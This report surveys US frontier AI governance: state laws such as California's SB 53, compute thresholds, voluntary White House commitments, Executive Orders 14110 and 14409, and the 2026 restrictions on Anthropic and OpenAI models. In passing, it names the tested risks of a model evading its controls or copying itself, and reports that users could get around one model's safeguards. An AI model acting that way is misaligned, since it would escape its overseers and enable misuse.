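# US federal rules for frontier AI developers outside national security: risk assessment, disclosure and incident reporting

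## What is frontier AI governance, and which part of it lies outside national security?

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, government programs and company commitments that cover the most capable general-purpose AI models and their developers. In the United States, part of it belongs to national security. Intelligence and defense agencies assess, largely in secret, what the models could do in a cyberattack or a weapons program. The rest is civilian and concerns how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must assess and address the dangers of their own models, and what they must tell the public and the civil authorities. Congress has not imposed these duties by statute on such companies as a class, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have.

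### Frontier models, compute and weights

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), supplied definitions that other legislatures have largely copied. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats these definitions nearly word for word. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, uses the same 10^26 figure, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors.

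Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would keep about ten thousand chips busy for a year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

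Legislators would presumably prefer to measure danger directly, but nobody can do that before a model exists. Heim and Koessler describe several practical advantages of using compute instead. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because using more compute costs more, small firms and university laboratories mostly fall outside the rules without needing an exemption. More compute has also tended to bring more capability, so compute has some connection with risk. Heim and Koessler claim no stronger link, and they would use the threshold only as a first filter to decide which models regulators examine. Tests of the model itself would then determine what safeguards it needs.

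Training compute may be becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that much capability now comes after training, when a model spends more computation on each answer or runs inside software that gives it tools and memory. A capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute specified by the legal threshold could still have the capabilities the threshold is meant to identify. Ansari nonetheless keeps the threshold as a pre-screen.

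A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation to limit how many models it covers. The official could not lower the threshold to cover a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

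Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American weights to its own ends. Frontier laws therefore require developers to protect their weights and to report some thefts of them as incidents.

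### Four duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same core in all of them: a written safety framework, an assessment of risk, measures to reduce it, and publication of the framework. Many of the texts also include incident reporting. For a civilian regime, these elements come down to four duties, and the example of a town swimming pool shows how they fit together.

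In a risk assessment, a frontier developer works out what could go wrong with a model before releasing it. Its staff, and sometimes outside testers, try to find out whether the model could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon or evade the controls around it.

The operator then writes a plan to post a lifeguard at the deep end, lock the chemical store, and clear the pool if chlorine reaches a set reading. A developer's equivalent is its safety framework, which sets out which capabilities would count as dangerous and how the company will respond if it finds them. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, much as the pool's rules apply when only staff are swimming.

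The disclosure rules in frontier AI laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but in California they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Incident reports from AI companies serve the same purpose as a pool operator's reports to the health department. If a swimmer stops breathing or gas leaks from the pump room, the operator reports it, and the department may discover that six other pools have the same faulty pump. The department can learn as much from a near miss, such as a leak at night in an empty building, as from an injury. AI laws and bills differ over how much harm has to occur before a developer must report an incident.

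Unlike a health code, which limits the chlorine in a pool, SB 53 leaves each developer to define its own danger thresholds. The advocacy group ARI objects, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Legislators had some reason not to impose such a requirement. ARI concedes that the companies hold the deep technical expertise, and CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed while the ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

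### Where the civilian part begins

Civilian law and national security deal with some of the same dangers. California's civilian statute covers cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which also concern the defense and intelligence agencies. A test result showing that a model can break into a power company's network could matter equally to civilian regulators and to those agencies.

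The difference lies in why the government wants the information, who receives it, and whether outsiders can read the rules. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly a security instrument. Its stated aims are to harden information systems against attack, protect American technology from theft by adversaries, and develop the country's own AI capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models are covered. The tests behind that decision are classified, so a developer cannot look them up the way it can look up California's threshold in the state's statute.

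Reports under California's SB 53 go to a civilian agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. The law's preamble gives accountability, competition and public trust as reasons for openness. The rules are public, but individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public instead gets an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

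Some federal bodies do both civilian and national security work. The Department of Commerce, the civilian department responsible for trade, industry and technical standards, also administers controls on sensitive exports. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. CAISI is a civilian body, but much of its testing concerns national security, and it is not required to publish the results. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

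Some people would draw the line around national security differently. ARI sees a clear national security connection in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and would accept limited federal preemption of state law in those areas if Congress first enacted strong rules. But sorting by type of danger would put nearly everything in California's definition of catastrophic risk on the security side, along with the public's claim to know how a company manages those risks. CSET instead divides information by who should receive it. Companies would publish their models' intended behavior and their approach to risk, with enough evidence for outside experts to judge it, while a body such as CAISI could receive more sensitive material on new capabilities and incidents. CSET sees strong reasons to make even that material public, because people outside government cannot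 respond to a danger they don't know about.

Civilian governance also covers harms far smaller than those the American frontier statutes address. These statutes concern catastrophic risk, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that helps a fraud ring empty a few thousand savings accounts falls far below that threshold, as does a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm. Such cases fall mostly under general law on consumer protection, product safety and liability. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. European frontier rules are broader and, as CSIS points out, also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

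### What each kind of rule can compel

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it can impose duties on private companies, set penalties and give courts the power to enforce them. For example, the FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation of its reporting duties, according to the Trahan office. Congress has not enacted the bill, so it is not yet binding.

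An agency rule, or regulation, fills in the details of a statute and binds companies much as the statute does, but the agency can act only within the authority the statute grants. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce use this procedure to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Without such a statute, an agency would have to find the authority for these requirements in an older law.

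An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot create new powers or appropriate money. Executive Order 14409 acknowledges both limits in its closing provisions, and it says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

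A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and only to the terms they accept. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary and, by CSIS's count, cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. How free a company feels to refuse such an agreement depends on the government's other powers. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the federal government issued a compulsory directive under existing export control law that blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

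### The laws and the bill

Three states have enacted frontier AI statutes. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the state's financial regulator, according to a law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI explains that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its main obligations begin only in 2028. These include a yearly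 outside audit of large developers' compliance, which California does not require.

The FRONTIER Act is the federal proposal closest to these laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, developers' duties would scale with their size, and incident reports would go to a new Commerce Department official.

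The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

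## What did federal policy ask of frontier developers from 2023 to 2025?

Federal policy on frontier AI began in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In October 2023 President Biden also ordered compulsory reporting to the Commerce Department. This was the only federal attempt to make frontier developers report as a class, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

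### What the companies promised

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) sets out the commitments in full, and several resemble duties that states later wrote into law. The companies agreed to red-team each major new model, with their own staff and outside experts attacking it to find out what harm it could do. The listed risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies would also publish a report on each significant new model and protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal employees. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments and each other. No commitment required a company to report an incident or to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

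The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. It was to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called it "only a first step" toward binding obligations. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

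In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The United States government did not run the scheme, but it is relevant to US policy because the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. That promise was stronger than anything in the earlier White House commitments, though each company would decide for itself how much risk was too much.

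Four developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to give government testers access to their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### How well they kept the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies that signed the American commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three quarters of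 the 480 judgments, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The 74% average better reflects how frontier developers behaved, because the White House signatories also included companies that largely do not develop models.

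Companies did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and in many cases passed by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% according to the paper's abstract. That figure fits the individual company scores better than the 22.9% in the results section. Eleven companies scored zero on model weight security, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider threat program.

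These grades measure disclosure, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to limit what they reveal about how they protect their weights. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

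The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. Vague wording made some points easy to earn. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

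### Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's name for broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a company had to report three things:

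- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how the holder guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, these duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model could still be dangerous. The order also required anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center to report the cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

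Officials deliberately set the main compute threshold above the models of the time. In its client alert *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calculated that the threshold was about 318 times the compute needed for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The firm also predicted that some developers would build models just under the threshold to avoid sharing sensitive information.

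The order required little compared with a full civilian regime. Companies had to hand over the results of tests they had run, but the order did not require them to fix the problems those tests revealed. It also gave the public no right to see the reports.

Commerce first used the power on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed requiring regular reports. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months. The bureau would reply with questions about test results, security and other risks, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last such activity, the company would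 have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

The burden looks modest for companies of this size. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

### Could a defense statute carry the scheme?

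Biden required the reports under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry toward military needs. Later presidents used it for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, for ventilators and vaccines. The act also lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

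The Bureau of Industry and Security based its case on those industry studies. It argued that makers of weapons and security software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable enough for military use. The government also needed to know whether an enemy could tamper with the models, or use them to develop weapons that the defense industry would have to prepare for. On this reasoning, the results of testing whether a model helps people make pathogens count as information about the country's defenses.

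Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued at a House hearing in March 2024 that the president lacked the authority to impose these obligations on private companies. He also warned that the government would be watching an entire industry for risks unrelated to production (The Washington Times, 2024).

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) develops the objection. Mehra argues that the president may demand information only to carry out the act, that the act exists to secure supplies of things the country needs for its defense, and that AI was not in short supply. Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear.

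Mehra's argument is stronger against the order's general aims than against its reporting duty. Mehra criticizes goals such as labeling AI content and preventing bias, but the reporting duty in section 4.2 covers biological weapons, software exploits and self-replicating models. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a clear connection to defense, a specific threat and a tangible military need.

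No court ruled on the question while the order was in force. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Biden's precedent made it harder for the company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but did not make every demand under the act lawful.

Even if the scheme was lawful, the statute it relied on limited how much it could inform the public. The act forbids the government to publish information collected this way unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Officials who learned that a model was dangerous would have been unable to routinely tell the people exposed to it.

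### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda, and directs White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under them.

The revocation ended the instruction for the Commerce Department to collect reports. The quarterly reports had never started, because the department had not issued a final rule. In practice, the country lost a one-time survey with confidential answers and the prospect of a regular system. The Defense Production Act was unaffected, so a later president could have tried again without new legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service, some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble those in the order he had revoked.

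### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Alongside the reporting scheme, the Biden administration arranged to test models by agreement with their developers. In November 2023 it announced the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Wang and colleagues credited only these two of the 16 White House signatories with sharing information with the government.

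The institute could not delay a model's release, but it chose to publish some of its test results. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart published an account of their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that December they published one on OpenAI's o1.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress had never established the institute by statute, so Lutnick needed only to announce the change. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing and would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

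Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan to preserve American dominance in AI. Gilbert (2025) notes in *Executive Order*, a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, that the order also directed officials to review policies that held back innovation and to change or revoke them.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It called for research into how the models work. It also recommended that agencies add AI to their cyber incident playbooks and encourage companies to share information about vulnerabilities. The plan gave these tasks to the government and did not propose requiring developers to assess their models, publish safety frameworks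 or report incidents. It also suggested steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, and a December 2025 executive order went further in opposing state AI laws.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Speed was the most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments. According to DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), binding requirements would take time, and the commitments would supply some accountability in the meantime. The Commerce Department indeed failed to finish its rule in almost fifteen months, even with a presidential order and an existing statute behind it. Unlike the compulsory scheme, the companies' promises also survived the change of president.

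There were also good reasons for flexibility. In 2023 nobody had a settled way to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the commitments describe safety testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so a test fixed in statute would probably have become outdated. The companies had the models and much of the expertise, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let developers try different methods and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul are probably the best result of this approach, since California later required large developers to publish such frameworks.

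The White House asked for flexibility but did not arrange for anyone to check the results. It set no penalties and did not specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its commitments. Even researchers who had written their own scoring criteria initially disagreed about a quarter of the time. Companies could also decline to sign, and xAI, the developer of Grok-3, is not among the 16 signatories.

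Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should state exactly what counts as compliance, and that companies should report publicly on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. This would preserve most of the flexibility and make broken promises easier to detect, but it would not give the government any way to enforce the commitments. The Biden White House had said from the start that enforcement would require new laws, and Congress did not pass any.

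## What does the federal government require of frontier developers now?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or regulation requires frontier developers as a class to assess their models, write safety frameworks, publish results or report incidents. Federal policy rests mainly on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and on a voluntary federal testing framework that the White House has refused to publish. In June 2026 the government went well beyond both when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

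### What the order sets up

The order was a response to AI models' growing skill at hacking. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Anthropic caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington in April 2026 when it announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. A draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to review such a model. Trump rejected that draft over fears that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

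Section 3 of the White House's text of the order sets out the process:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
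3. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

This kind of test measures a dangerous ability directly, so it could identify a fairly small model that is very good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. But the test covers only cyber capabilities. As the order is written, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

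The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not describe this period as a review before public release, although press reports often do. The order also does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access lasts or specify when anyone else may use the model. If a developer and the government agreed, they could limit a model to the trusted partners indefinitely.

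The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge. The Brennan Center doubts this will work well, because the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little wider expertise in AI, and CISA has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of its standards institute. The order does not mention CAISI, the institute's AI testing center. On May 5 the administration had announced new agreements that gave CAISI early access to several developers' models, according to EY. Officials soon told CAISI to take down its announcement while the White House worked on the order, a source told Axios' *AI+ Government*.

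A separate part of the order directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If a model found a flaw in software that hospitals use, for example, the clearinghouse would confirm the flaw and help get a patch to the hospitals before attackers could exploit it. It would also coordinate the search for such flaws. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* advises infrastructure operators to follow the clearinghouse's creation closely. The clearinghouse deals with software flaws generally, and the order gives it no role in recording harm that AI models cause.

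The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement concerns only what section 3 authorizes, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export control powers against a model without contradicting the order's wording. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to insist on the 30-day limit.

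### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the federal testing framework with developers. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over the text at the White House with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some companies had already seen a draft and sent back edits. Officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final version, so the companies are largely working from memory, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's lack of incident reporting.

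The public knows the framework's contents only from anonymous accounts. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and one of Axios' sources later summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

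During the 30-day review, a developer would store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who used it and limit its own employees' access. A range of administration officials would carry out the review, with no single agency responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the limits on employee access appear to cover internal use, which many earlier proposals ignored. They would probably cover only a small part of it, though, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then a company's staff may have been using a model for months.

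The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. Some developers of these models expect to benefit from facing fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also applies to the leading Chinese models, whose developers were unlikely to join a voluntary scheme anyway. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

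### The fight over publication

The White House decided to share the framework only with participating companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies participate and what legal authority the government has for it.

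The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to release the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In an October 30 letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, withheld all 30 records it had found. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cited confidential business information and legally privileged advice. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on these arguments.

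The office did have to list the records it was withholding. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 are messages, nearly all of them emails, in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated June 25, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before it finished the written terms for doing so. The government pointed to only one record on the legal authority for the framework, a draft executive order from May.

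The government has a reasonable case for keeping its test questions and results secret. If it published them, hostile governments could learn what American officials consider most dangerous, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the framework with export controls, under which the government has for decades published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could therefore work out whether the rules applied to them.

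Secrecy also leaves foreign governments uncertain about the framework. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents a developer from sharing its model with them. Britain, for instance, has a government institute that tests frontier models, and an American company would need to know whether it could still give that institute early access.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

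In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, and Fable 5, a version for the general public. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

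The decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon that users could get around the models' safeguards against finding software flaws. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Officials had not yet built the executive order's testing process, and neither the NSA's classified test nor the 30-day review played any part in the decision.

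Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security. On June 26 officials let the company offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The restrictions ended on July 1, having lasted 19 days. De Mooy observes that Anthropic's customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an important supplier, and that the government had not published criteria for such a decision or a path to reinstatement.

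Many people also suspected a political motive. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened their case by publicly celebrating the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar abilities, an article in Lawfare noted.

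### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers whom the administration had approved, which suggests that a grudge against Anthropic is not the whole explanation. OpenAI complained that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

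The administration approved a broad release on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model the next day. De Mooy puts the number of organizations with approved access at roughly 100 and notes that the government has not published its criteria for choosing them. The choice could matter commercially because a bank or software company that gets a leading model two weeks before its rivals can find and fix its own weaknesses first.

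Google seems to have had an easier time. On July 21, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### The NSA's role since the summer

VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. VandeHei also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but did not name the models or give the legal basis for stopping them.

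The government has also tried to influence what companies research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials asked them to pause this work, partly because they feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat. A rule about releases would not cover such research, because the danger could arise before a company had a product to submit.

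Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the appointment moves AI policy further from civilian bodies. One practical argument for this is that the NSA is, in VandeHei's view, the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle a sudden failure of encryption. Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues instead that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

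### Is this a licensing system?

The executive order says that the government is not creating a licensing system, which would require a company to get official permission before it sells a product. Critics reply that developers of the strongest closed models now need permission anyway, because those developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argues that the limited release of GPT-5.6 shows Anthropic was not a special case. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps do. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

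People who usually oppose regulation have reached much the same conclusion as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement "de facto licensing" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames a lack of preparation. Khan argues that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which led to a "vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported.

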